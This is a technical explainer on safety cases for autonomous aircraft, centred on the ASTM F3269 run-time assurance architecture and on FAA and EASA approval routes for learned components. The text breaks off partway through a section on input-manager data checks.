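# Safety Cases for Highly Autonomous Aircraft and the ASTM F3269 Standard for Run-Time Assurance

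## What a safety case for an autonomous aircraft has to show

Run-time assurance (RTA) is a way to keep an aircraft safe in flight by monitoring an unproven function and overriding it when needed. The function may be an autopilot built on a neural network, a component from the car industry, or anything else whose makers cannot supply the evidence that aviation authorities normally expect. The standards organisation ASTM International set out an architecture for RTA in 2017 as standard F3269 and revised it in 2021. A developer who follows F3269 still has to persuade an authority that the aircraft as a whole may fly. One way is to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

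### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim in a safety case is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this drone will not leave its approved area". The evidence is whatever bears on the claim, such as test reports, calculations, flight records and design reviews. The argument explains why that evidence is a reason to believe the claim. For example, if the evidence is five hundred hours without an incident over flat farmland in summer, the argument has to explain why those hours are relevant to a winter flight along a ridge. If the explanation is poor, the hours give little support to a claim about that flight. The stated use matters for the same reason, since a drone that is acceptably safe over fields may not be acceptably safe over a city.

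Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims become "goals", the reasoning becomes "strategies" and the items of evidence become "solutions", each with its own shape, and arrows run from the top claim down to the evidence. Written out as text, a very small case for a drone with a conventional autopilot has three lines:

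- Goal (rectangle): The drone does not leave its approved area.
- Strategy (parallelogram): Argue that the autopilot software meets its requirements in all conditions of use.
- Solution (circle): Reviews of the autopilot's code, and results of tests written from its requirements.

A real case can run to hundreds of boxes, and a strategy normally splits its goal into smaller goals before any evidence appears.

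### How severity sets the rate and the rigour

Civil aviation regulators grade each failure condition by its effect and set a tolerable frequency for each grade, which limits what a safety case can treat as safe enough. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers large aeroplanes. For small aeroplanes, the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) has a sliding scale with four classes, from light single-engined aeroplanes up to commuter aircraft. The table gives the two ends of the range. Its letters are design assurance levels, explained below, for the primary system that performs a function.

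| Failure condition | Typical effect | Large and commuter aeroplanes: rate per flight hour, level | Light single-engined aeroplanes: rate per flight hour, level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻³, D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁴, C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷, B | 10⁻⁵, C |
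| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹, A | 10⁻⁶, C |

A failure with no effect on safety has no rate limit. Engineers calculate each rate as an average by dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur, over the lives of all aeroplanes of the type, by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. At 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes each flying 3,000 hours a year would have a given catastrophic condition about once in 333 years.

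The figures come from accident history. For light single-engined aeroplanes, the FAA started from about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility. It attributed roughly a tenth of these to failures of the aeroplane's systems, which gives 10⁻⁵ per hour. It then assumed about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aeroplane and divided the 10⁻⁵ equally among them, giving 10⁻⁶ for each. An aircraft with many more such conditions needs a stricter figure for each one, and the FAA acknowledged that complex aeroplanes might fall between its classes. The grades are also based on having people on board, whereas the severity of a failure on an unoccupied aircraft depends mostly on who is underneath or nearby.

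In addition to the numerical requirements, no single failure on a large aeroplane may be catastrophic, however rare it is. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. The rule therefore covers common-cause failures, in which one fault disables both a function and its protection. For example, if a monitor uses the same camera as the autopilot it checks, one camera fault could disable both.

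Rates of this kind suit a pump or a relay, which wears out at a measurable pace. A mistake in software is different. It sits in the program from the first day and produces the same wrong result whenever the triggering conditions come round, so there is no natural failure rate to measure. Testing every state of a complex system is impossible or impractical, as the FAA accepts in its guidance for large aeroplanes, and applicants may rely on disciplined development instead. They plan the work, check the requirements, check the design against them, and keep records showing that they found and corrected their errors. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work must be. The design assurance level, from A (strictest) to E, expresses the required rigour. (The FAA writes "development assurance level" for the same grade.)

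Four industry documents describe how to do the work:

- SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development of the aircraft and its systems as a whole, including the validation of requirements and the verification that the design meets them.
- SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers the safety assessment, the analysis that identifies failure conditions and works out how likely they are.
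- DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, covers the development and verification of airborne software.
- DO-254, also from RTCA, covers airborne electronic hardware.

None of them is law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as part of an acceptable means of compliance, but not the only one. An applicant who chooses that means must follow it in all applicable respects.

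### Where a trained network breaks the chain

DO-178C relies on tracing the aircraft's needs through increasingly detailed requirements to lines of code. For example, the requirement "The drone shall turn back when it comes within 50 metres of the boundary" might correspond to a line like "if distance is less than 50, turn back". A reviewer can trace the requirement to the code and back. Testers who have read only the requirement know to try 49, 50 and 51 metres, and a coverage tool then shows which parts of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran or matches no requirement, the developers have found either a missing test or an unintended function, and they must deal with it.

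A neural network could replace the rule, using camera images to pick a landing spot clear of people. The network is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data or by trial and error. Its program is a short set of loops that multiply numbers by stored weights and add up the results. Much the same loops could recognise handwriting. This network detects people because of its weights, perhaps millions of them, which an optimisation procedure set rather than an engineer. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers from Airbus, Thales and other companies, describes one of the two main differences for certification as the fact that conventional software's behaviour depends essentially on instructions, while a learned component's depends on data.

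The first edition of F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), lists requirements, the elimination of unintended functionality, traceability and coverage, and test cases as evidence that is hard to produce for such functions. All of it is hard to produce for the landing-spot network. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels amount to a person, so the training images stand in for the detailed requirement, and they are only a sample of what the camera will meet. A reviewer cannot trace the requirement "detect people" to any individual weight. Coverage is easy to achieve but almost worthless as evidence, because a single photograph can run practically every line of the program. The weights can contain an unintended function without any suspicious code. The network might have learned to look for shadows instead of people,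 and nobody would notice until an overcast day. Test cases are also weaker evidence for a network. A tester who tries a simple rule at 49 and 51 metres can rely on it in between, but a network may give different answers for two images that look alike to a person.

A deeper mismatch is that engineers working to DO-178C look for mistakes, but a network can be wrong even when nobody has made one. Delseny and colleagues describe three sources of error that belong to learning itself. The family of functions that the network can represent may not contain the right one. The training data are only a sample, so they may favour a function other than the best one in that family. And the optimisation may stop before it reaches even that function. The other main difference they name, that learning is fundamentally stochastic while classical solutions are essentially deterministic, is easier to overstate.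 Chance enters during training, but a network whose weights no longer change can give the same output for the same input every time. An applicant who demonstrates this repeatability still has not shown that the outputs are correct.

SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews whether the existing set of standards is compatible with how engineers develop machine-learning systems, and outlines what a new standard would need.

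### Proof before flight and protection during it

All the methods so far are forms of design-time assurance, which uses controlled development, analysis and test to show before flight that a function behaves as required. Run-time assurance instead relies on proven parts to limit what an unproven function can do in flight. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the second edition of F3269, calls the unproven function the complex function and lists the proven parts as an input manager, a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch. The complex function flies the aircraft until the monitor detects that the function is behaving incorrectly or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state. The monitor then hands control to a recovery function.

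The goal in the drone's three-line case stays the same, but the strategy and the solution change. The strategy is now to argue that a proven monitor and a proven backup turn the drone round before it reaches the boundary, whatever the autopilot commands. The solution now consists of tests of the monitor, the backup and the switch, and a calculation of how much room the drone needs to turn in the worst wind and at the highest speed the case allows. These replace the evidence about the autopilot.

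This simplifies the work, since a rule about distance to a boundary is far easier to specify than a rule about what a person looks like. The proven parts must still meet whatever design assurance level the safety assessment requires, and for software that usually means following the same DO-178C chain from requirement to code, applied to a smaller and simpler program. The safety case must also show some things that the old one did not. The monitor must detect trouble early enough, the backup must be able to handle the aircraft in whatever state the autopilot leaves it, and no common cause may disable both the autopilot and its protection. Where the hazard is hard to specify, as with people under a landing drone, the monitor may need the same ability that made the network hard to certify.

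Run-time assurance does not make the complex function good at its job. A drone whose autopilot heads for the boundary every few minutes may be safe but useless. ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for poor design of the complex function, and presents it as an alternative or a complement to design-time assurance.

### From Simplex to F3269

The idea of run-time assurance predates the current interest in neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who took part in the standard's revision and describe it in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to 1998, when Seto and co-workers proposed the "Simplex architecture" in a paper on upgrading control systems while they run. The architecture lets an operator try a better controller on a working plant while the old, reliable one stands ready to take over. In 2001 Lui Sha brought the scheme to aerospace under the motto "using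 simplicity to control complexity", meaning that a simple control subsystem in which engineers have high confidence protects a more capable one in which they have less. Sha also saw a use for it outside safety, in semiconductor manufacturing, where the protection would let engineers pursue better performance. Automatic ground collision avoidance, now in service on US Air Force F-16s, is an early use of the same pattern in flight, with the human pilot in place of the unproven function.

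Two studies for the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the scheme for aircraft. In 2013 Clark and colleagues called it "run time assurance". They surveyed ways to compute the border between safe and unsafe states, and considered which of those computations should be done during design and which have to be done in flight. In 2015 Schierman and colleagues studied adaptive flight control, in which the controller changes as it flies. They considered protection at several levels, from the inner control loop through guidance and flight management up to planning a fleet's mission, and allowed for several recovery functions where Sha had one. They also constructed a safety case argument for certifying the protected system. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the seminal work on run-time assurance for adaptive flight control. In 2016 Hook and colleagues extended the approach to cheap off-the-shelf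 autopilots for small crewed aeroplanes. They noted that the complex function need not be a complete black box, and that an applicant can claim partial credit for whatever assurance its developers have already done.

ASTM's committee on uncrewed aircraft approved the first edition, F3269-17, in September 2017 and the second, F3269-21, in July 2021. ASTM lists the second as active. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two texts, shows substantial changes, including to the definition of a complex function. The 2017 edition defined it as software whose effect on the aircraft was difficult to predict. The 2021 edition defines it as any function, in software or hardware, that has not gone through accepted design assurance. A car component with predictable behavior therefore counts as complex if it has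 no aviation design assurance evidence.

The first edition dealt with the flight behaviour of an uncrewed aircraft, and its monitor watched the state of that aircraft. The second edition, from 2021, protects a "Larger System", usually the whole aircraft but possibly only one of its subsystems, and the monitor may also examine the complex function's output directly. It also requires the designer to work out the RTA coverage, which is the set of operating conditions in which the monitor and recovery function both work, and it limits use of the system to those conditions. This may be the most important change for a safety case, because the designer must state where the protection stops. The committee also added provisions for monitors that disagree and more worked examples, including a machine-learning autopilot. It replaced a detailed scheme of named time delays with a general duty to quantify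 timing and latency. Another stated aim was to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with as little change to the approval as possible, which is close to the purpose Seto's group had in 1998.

The title of the 2021 edition no longer mentions uncrewed aircraft, but ASTM developed the text with them in mind and says only that it "may be applicable" to aspects of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. The standard provides an architecture. To comply, a designer derives requirements from the standard, writes them into the specification of the Larger System, and then validates and verifies them by accepted engineering practice. The standard contains no figure for how far a particular drone must stay from its boundary and no finding that any monitor is good enough. The applicant proposes these, and the aviation authority accepts or refuses them. According to ASTM, no accepted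 formal guidance existed for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft that contain complex functions when it completed the second edition.

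## Choosing the approval route and the level of assurance

An authority judges a safety case under a particular set of rules, and the developer often has some choice of which rules apply. In late 2026 three routes matter most for autonomous aircraft. In the United States a developer can apply for a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, or wait for Part 108, a proposed rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. In Europe a drone operator can apply for an authorisation in the "specific" category, which covers medium-risk flights. If the aircraft has a learned component, further guidance applies, which the FAA and its European counterpart are still writing.

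### Type certification in the United States

An applicant for a type certificate must show that the design meets the airworthiness regulations for its class of aircraft. The regulations on systems and equipment are performance-based, requiring each system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. Version I of the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains how the agency would apply these regulations to AI. It separates "learned AI", whose behaviour stays fixed in service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in flight. The FAA expects the existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI. Learning AI may need new regulations, and the FAA gives it lower priority. A developer who wants approval in the next few years should therefore freeze the network's weights before delivery.

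The regulations may be adequate, but the FAA has no general method for showing that a neural network complies with them. It settles the method one project at a time through issue papers, in which the agency and the applicant record a novel question and agree on the evidence that will answer it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes one that the FAA has approved. It covers a small neural network at Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots in place of a slower conventional calculation. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain (the stated conditions in which it should work), details of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then agreed to a means of compliance at design assurance level D, the lowest level that carries any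 requirements. The precedent is useful but narrow, because a pilot can ignore a bad altitude recommendation, whereas an autopilot acts on its own output.

The FAA planned to generalise from such projects. It scheduled drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo for late 2024, position papers on particular uses for early 2026, and advisory circulars for no fixed date. On 28 September 2026 the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts, so it is unclear whether the agency had finished these documents or delayed them. The roadmap is still at Version I, as far as public documents show. The FAA estimated in the roadmap that harmonised methods for high-criticality learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

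Run-time assurance appears in the roadmap only as a research topic. The FAA asked three questions: whether designers had built the monitor's model correctly, why the secondary system is only a backup if it can guarantee safe performance, and how confident anyone can be in that guarantee. The second is easy to answer for many designs, because a backup that climbs away or lands is safe but cannot finish the mission. The other two are harder, and designers have to answer them in the safety case for their particular aircraft.

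Congress may change the process around issue papers. *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill on 15 September that would give the FAA 180 days to publish a plan for its issue papers, its use of consensus standards and its certification policy. The bill would also have the FAA ensure that uncrewed aircraft match the safety, performance and redundancy of crewed aircraft on similar missions. It sets no numerical standard for the comparison and has no provisions specific to AI.

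### The proposed Part 108

Most commercial drones in the United States now fly under Part 107, which requires a pilot or a chain of observers to keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. The proposed Part 108 would make longer flights routine. The drone would not need a type certificate. Its manufacturer would instead declare that the design meets consensus standards, which industry bodies such as ASTM write and the FAA would have to accept first.

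The proposal would also move responsibility from the pilot to the operating company. Pearl and Badgi describe the terms in *Beyond Line of Sight*, published in August 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Nobody would need a traditional pilot's certificate. The company would train its own staff, appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for safety, and assign flight coordinators to monitor individual flights. The requirements would become stricter across five categories of increasing population density below the aircraft.

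For an autonomous drone, the terms that matter most concern other aircraft. Many crewed aircraft broadcast their position by radio, which a drone can detect with a simple receiver, but others do not. The FAA proposed requiring drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast only in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C) or over the most densely populated areas. Ryan (2026) explained in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that elsewhere, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would in certain circumstances have to give way to the drone. Aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport would be exempt.

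These terms affect how much of the safety case depends on learned components. For flights over open country, a developer might need only a receiver and a simple rule for avoiding the aircraft whose broadcasts it picks up. Over a city centre, the drone would also need to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, using cameras, radar or sound, and developers often use neural networks for this. But a drone could satisfy the proposed rule and still be unsafe. Pearl and Badgi object that population density is a poor guide to the chance of a collision in the air, though a reasonable one to the harm a falling drone could do. Some thinly populated areas have frequent low-level traffic. They want the FAA to require detection wherever a drone has a meaningful risk of meeting aircraft that aren't broadcasting. A developer preparing a case for flights over farmland would be wise to study the local traffic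 whatever the FAA decides.

The timetable has slipped twice. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, nearly eleven months after the date Congress had set, and then had 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final rule. In January 2026 it reopened the comment period on right of way and position broadcasting. Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA filed the final rule on 10 July with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under review on the morning of 8 December, the day after the deadline. The final rule's text is not public, so developers can plan only around the proposal.

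### Europe's specific category and SORA

European law sorts drone flights into three categories. The "open" category needs no prior authorisation, the "certified" category resembles crewed aviation, and the "specific" category lies between them. In the specific category the operator applies to the national aviation authority with a risk assessment. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS developed. It works as follows:

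1. The operator describes the flight, including the aircraft, the area and the procedures.
2. The drone's size and speed and the density of people below give a ground risk class. Measures that reduce harm, such as a parachute, can lower it.
3. The chance of meeting crewed aircraft gives an air risk class from a (lowest) to d.
4. The two classes together give a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI.
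5. The SAIL determines how strong the evidence must be for each item on a list of safety objectives, which covers design, maintenance, training and procedures.

For example, a flight with a final ground risk class of 3 and an air risk class of b has a SAIL of II, and the operator can meet many of the objectives by declaration. If the ground risk class is 6, the SAIL rises to V, and the drone needs a type certificate. A flight with a ground risk class above 7 falls outside the specific category.

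SORA grades the operation, so replacing a conventional autopilot with a learned one does not by itself change the SAIL, though it may make the design objectives harder to meet. Under a separate containment requirement, the operator must show that the drone will not stray into neighbouring areas where it could do more harm. The more exposed those areas are, the stronger the evidence must be. Run-time assurance with a boundary monitor suits this requirement well.

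### EASA's levels of AI and the EU AI Act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much a human remains involved. EASA (2026) summarised the scheme for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September:

- **Level 0:** The system gathers and analyses information automatically, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** The system helps a person to obtain information, analyse it or decide.
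- **Level 2:** The system makes decisions or acts automatically, and a person oversees it.
- **Level 3:** The system operates with limited or no human intervention in real time.

The level describes the human role and is separate from the design assurance level. A level 1 system can be highly critical if pilots depend on it, while a level 3 system on a tiny drone may be hardly critical. The same autopilot may fit level 2 if a remote pilot watches each flight and can step in, but it is at level 3 if nobody can intervene in time.

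EASA's first proposed rules on AI cover levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA published the rules on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. They respond to the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI in areas such as data, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new aviation rules in certain domains must take those requirements into account. EASA describes the NPA as detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness" that support the use of AI in those domains and could later extend to others.

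The NPA is also generic. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to carry the framework into the regulations for each aviation domain. EASA's September 2026 summary lists the first proposal among its recent work but does not mention publication of the second. Until binding rules exist, EASA handles applications through special conditions and other project-specific documents. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA will at first accept learned components only if they are at design assurance level C or below and were trained offline by supervised learning, in which the network learns from examples with known answers.

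That last condition matters for autopilots, because developers often train them by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in simulation. Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's *Concept Paper* on AI, released on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also explores level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The issue is guidance, not law, and its consultation closed on 12 August. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for the rulemaking task behind the NPA, bases that task on the previous issue, which covers only levels 1 and 2. Europe therefore has draft guidance but no proposed rule for fully autonomous aircraft with networks trained by reinforcement learning.

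### The joint standard for machine learning

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. The standard, which will be numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, is meant to work alongside DO-178C and the other established documents. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic may eventually rely on it.

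The standard is still a draft. In August 2025 the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. By early December 2026 the target on EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page was 31 December, with a committee meeting due on 7 December. A report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning has a target of 30 June 2027. The first release will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

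Publishing the standard will not guarantee that regulators accept it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries about whether it will arrive in time for the agency's rulemaking. The FAA thinks it puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on measuring the finished network. An applicant who wants approval from both agencies may therefore need records of how the team built the network for EASA and measurements of the deployed network for the FAA. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two agencies agreed in June 2026 to work on harmonising their approval pathways, but applicants do not yet have a common method.

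### Dividing the work between pilot and aircraft

Whichever route applies, the applicant has to state exactly what the aircraft does for itself. The FAA considers "autonomous aircraft" too broad a term for setting requirements. In the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), it asks applicants to consider individual tasks and puts the automation of each into one of four categories:

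- **Assistive:** The automation helps the pilot, who performs the task.
- **Supervised:** The automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over.
- **Alternative:** The automation performs the task without supervision, but perhaps not in all conditions. The pilot performs it in the others.
- **Autonomous:** The automation performs the task, and the pilot has no means of doing so.

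Moving from "alternative" to "autonomous" automation is a large step for run-time assurance (RTA). F3269 limits use of the system to its RTA coverage, where the monitor and the recovery function both work. A pilot can take over from alternative automation where the coverage ends, but nobody can take over from autonomous automation, and the FAA requires it to behave appropriately in all possible operational conditions. The FAA also observes that aircraft occasionally meet conditions their designers and operators did not plan for, and that pilots have traditionally dealt with them. A safety case for a fully autonomous aircraft has to address those conditions another way, such as with operating limits that keep the aircraft well inside the coverage, or a recovery function that still works in conditions the designers did not expect.

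Two ASTM documents help with the division of work. One is F3758-26, ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026), published in July. It offers methods for analysing how functions move from a human pilot to aircraft systems, and for checking whether each has enough authority for the responsibilities it receives. An applicant can use the results in hazard analysis and in early discussions with the aviation authority. The guide does not advise on which responsibilities to automate, and ASTM does not present it as a means of compliance. It also assumes that a human pilot is in command, on board or elsewhere, and was written with one pilot per aircraft in mind. A company with one person in charge of twenty drones would have to judge how much of the analysis applies.

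The other document is a May 2025 white paper from AC377, ASTM's committee on autonomy in aviation. It addresses the pilot and flight-crew requirements in Part 23, the US airworthiness rules for small aeroplanes. ASTM International (2025) summarised the paper's approach as having designers identify the safety purpose of each requirement and show that the aircraft achieves it, whether through a person or an automated system. For example, if a rule requires a warning that gives the pilot time to correct a dangerous condition, the designer of an uncrewed aircraft could argue that the rule's purpose is to get the condition corrected, and show that the automation does this in time. This is an industry committee's interpretation of the rules, and an applicant still needs the FAA to agree.

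The FAA and EASA also use different vocabularies. The FAA asks designers to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because they suggest that automation has human capabilities and because they can blur responsibility. EASA has used "human-AI teaming" for its level 2, so the same autopilot may need a different description for each agency.

### The official status of F3269

ASTM has always intended F3269 for use in approvals and hoped that authorities would accept it. In the 2017 edition, ASTM "envisioned" that applicants would use the standard as a means of compliance. In the second edition, it "anticipated" that the standard would provide a means to accept functions that had been difficult to certify (ASTM International, 2021).

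When the FAA formally accepts an ASTM standard for small aeroplanes, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) accepted F3264-24 for normal-category aeroplanes from 20 May 2025, with some changes. The FAA had accepted the previous version, F3264-21, in the same way. No comparable notice for F3269 has been found from the FAA or any other authority. Mike Vukas, an FAA employee, co-wrote Nagarajan and colleagues' account of the revision. His role is evidence that the FAA took part in the work, but not that it has accepted the standard.

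An applicant can still propose F3269 for a single project, through an issue paper in the United States or as part of the evidence for a SORA in Europe. Any agreement by the authority covers only that project. Part 108 could change this, since the FAA would have to accept consensus standards before manufacturers could declare that they meet them. F3269 comes from ASTM's committee on uncrewed aircraft and would be a natural candidate, but its inclusion depends on the final rule and later FAA decisions.

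### One learned autopilot on two aircraft

Suppose a company has trained a neural network to steer an aircraft along a route and around obstacles, then frozen its weights. The company wants to install the network on a five-kilogram crop-surveying drone and on a passenger airliner. Nobody would be able to take over in time on either aircraft.

| | Small drone over fields | Passenger airliner |
|---|---|---|
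| Worst effect of a wrong command | Crash, with a small chance of hitting someone | Death of everyone on board |
| US route | Part 107 waiver now, perhaps Part 108 later | Type certificate |
| European route | Specific category, SAIL II in the example above | Type certificate |
| Design assurance level | D may be appropriate | A |
| Way to assure the network itself | FAA issue paper now, ED-324 when published | No accepted method |

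The drone's assurance level comes from the FAA's roadmap, in which the agency accepts that level D may be appropriate on small uncrewed aircraft even for systems that could cause a loss of control. The company can then either gather evidence about the network itself, as Collins did for its altitude tool, or surround the network with an RTA system. ASTM requires the proven parts of that system to meet level D too. DO-178C has 26 objectives for level D software, compared with 71 for level A, so a small company could manage the work. RTA is probably cheaper for keeping the drone inside its area, but it helps less with obstacles, because the monitor would have to detect them too.

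The first option is not available for the airliner, because EASA does not yet accept learned components at level A or B and the first release of ED-324 will not cover them. Work at level A is still research. For example, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) develops a safety argument for a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. The argument uses the "Overarching Properties", a framework of three general claims: that the developers have defined the right behaviour, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything else in the system is harmless. Another report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such technology with confidence.

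The RTA option moves the level A work to the monitor, the recovery function and the switch, but the network may still need some assurance. Under the ARP4754 guidelines, when a catastrophe requires errors in two independent parts, an applicant can develop one part to level A and the other to a lower level, but normally no lower than C. F3269 sets no such minimum for the complex function, so an applicant who relied on F3269 alone would fall short of the usual practice for airliners. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA does not lower the level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. Before it designs anything, the company should settle with the authority whether an independent RTA system justifies level C for the network. At level C, ED-324 could at least cover the network.

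If the network steers towards danger once in 100 flight hours and the protection fails independently of it, the airliner's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour allows the protection to fail once in ten million interventions. The FAA gives no equivalent limit for the drone, but the 10⁻³ per hour associated with level D on crewed aeroplanes would allow one failure in ten. To support these figures by testing alone, with 95% confidence and no failures, the company would need about 30 million representative interventions for the airliner and about 30 for the drone. It could fly 30 in an afternoon but could not fly 30 million, so the airliner's case would have to depend mainly on analysis and on the rigour of the development.

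A light single-engined aeroplane would be an intermediate step. Catastrophic failures in that class require level C, which ED-324's first release covers. The AC377 white paper also applies to aeroplanes of this size. If the company wants to carry people with its autopilot, this is a more realistic place to start than an airliner. In Europe, however, an aircraft without a pilot would still be at level 3 and outside the proposed rules.

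## Building the architecture that F3269 specifies

A company that chooses run-time assurance for its crop-surveying drone has to build proven parts around the neural network and connect them as the standard specifies. The 2021 edition of F3269 contains 32 numbered requirements in five series: RTAS for the system as a whole, IM for the input manager, SM for the safety monitor, RS for the switch and RF for the recovery functions. ASTM uses "shall" for what a designer must do to comply, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. Every requirement uses "shall" except RF-003, which recommends that a recovery function signal the monitor when it cannot produce a command. Most other recommendations appear in separate lists of best practices.

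### The path of one command

Suppose the drone has fixed wings, flies at 20 metres per second and carries a network that steers it along the crop rows. Its recovery function is a conventional program that turns the drone back towards the middle of the field. A single command then takes this path:

1. Sensors measure the drone's position, heading, bank angle and airspeed. The readings go to the network and to the input manager.
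2. The network calculates a command, such as "bank 30 degrees left", and sends it to the switch. If the monitor checks commands, a copy goes to the input manager.
3. The input manager checks the readings and the copied command, and passes the results on.
4. The recovery function uses the checked readings to calculate its own command, so that it has one ready.
5. The safety monitor compares the drone's situation with the trigger threshold and tells the switch which source to use.
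6. The switch passes that source's command to the flight controls, which move the ailerons.

The designer must include every part and interface, but may distribute them across hardware and software as convenient. For example, Nagarajan and colleagues would allow the input checks to be built into the other proven parts instead of a separate unit.

The table lists the mandatory requirements for each part. ASTM lets the designer choose the evidence, and the last column gives one possibility.

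| Part | Mandatory requirements | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system (RTAS) | Develop the proven parts to the required assurance level (001). Include all parts and interfaces (002). Quantify delays and deal with their effects (003). Prevent harmful jolts when the source changes (004). Work out the RTA coverage and stay inside it (005, 006). Define the bounds and the trigger threshold (007, 008). Detect and handle failures of the proven parts (009). | Safety assessment, timing measurements on the flight computer, tests that disable each proven part in turn |
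| Input manager (IM) | Accept assured and unassured data, and the network's commands if the monitor watches them (001). Condition all unassured data (002). Check all data for dynamic consistency (003). Supply the monitor and the recovery function (004, 005). Report the quality of the data, such as accuracy and latency (006). | Replays of recorded flights with stuck, corrupted and late readings added |
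| Safety monitor (SM) | Take data from the input manager (001). Select exactly one source at a time (002). Watch commands, aircraft behaviour or both (003). Detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state (004). Activate a suitable recovery function at the threshold (005). Support changes of source in both directions and between recovery functions (006). Rank the recovery functions and resolve conflicts between monitors, if there are several (007–009). | Simulated flights in which a hostile test program replaces the network |
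| Recovery function (RF) | Use only assured data from the input manager (001). Have a command available when selected (002). Send it to the switch (004). Keep the output within the predefined bounds (005). | Simulated takeovers from the full range of states at the threshold, then flight tests |
| Switch (RS) | Take selections only from the monitor (001). Pass on only the selected source (002). Have exactly one source at all times (003). | Tests of every change of source, including lost signals |

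### Checking the data

The network may use any data, including readings from cheap sensors with no aviation evidence behind them, but the input manager has to check unassured readings before the monitor or the recovery function can use them. There are two kinds of check.

Data conditioning checks each reading on its own. In ASTM's example, a magnetometer sends the drone's heading as a 32-bit unsigned integer, which can hold any whole number from zero to about 4.3 billion. A heading must be between 0 and 360 degrees, so a value of 70,000 must come from a fault, and the input manager marks it as invalid. The standard prints this example under dynamic consistency, the other kind of check, but it fits the standard's description of data conditioning. Conditioning can also reject values that are not numbers and messages in the wrong format.

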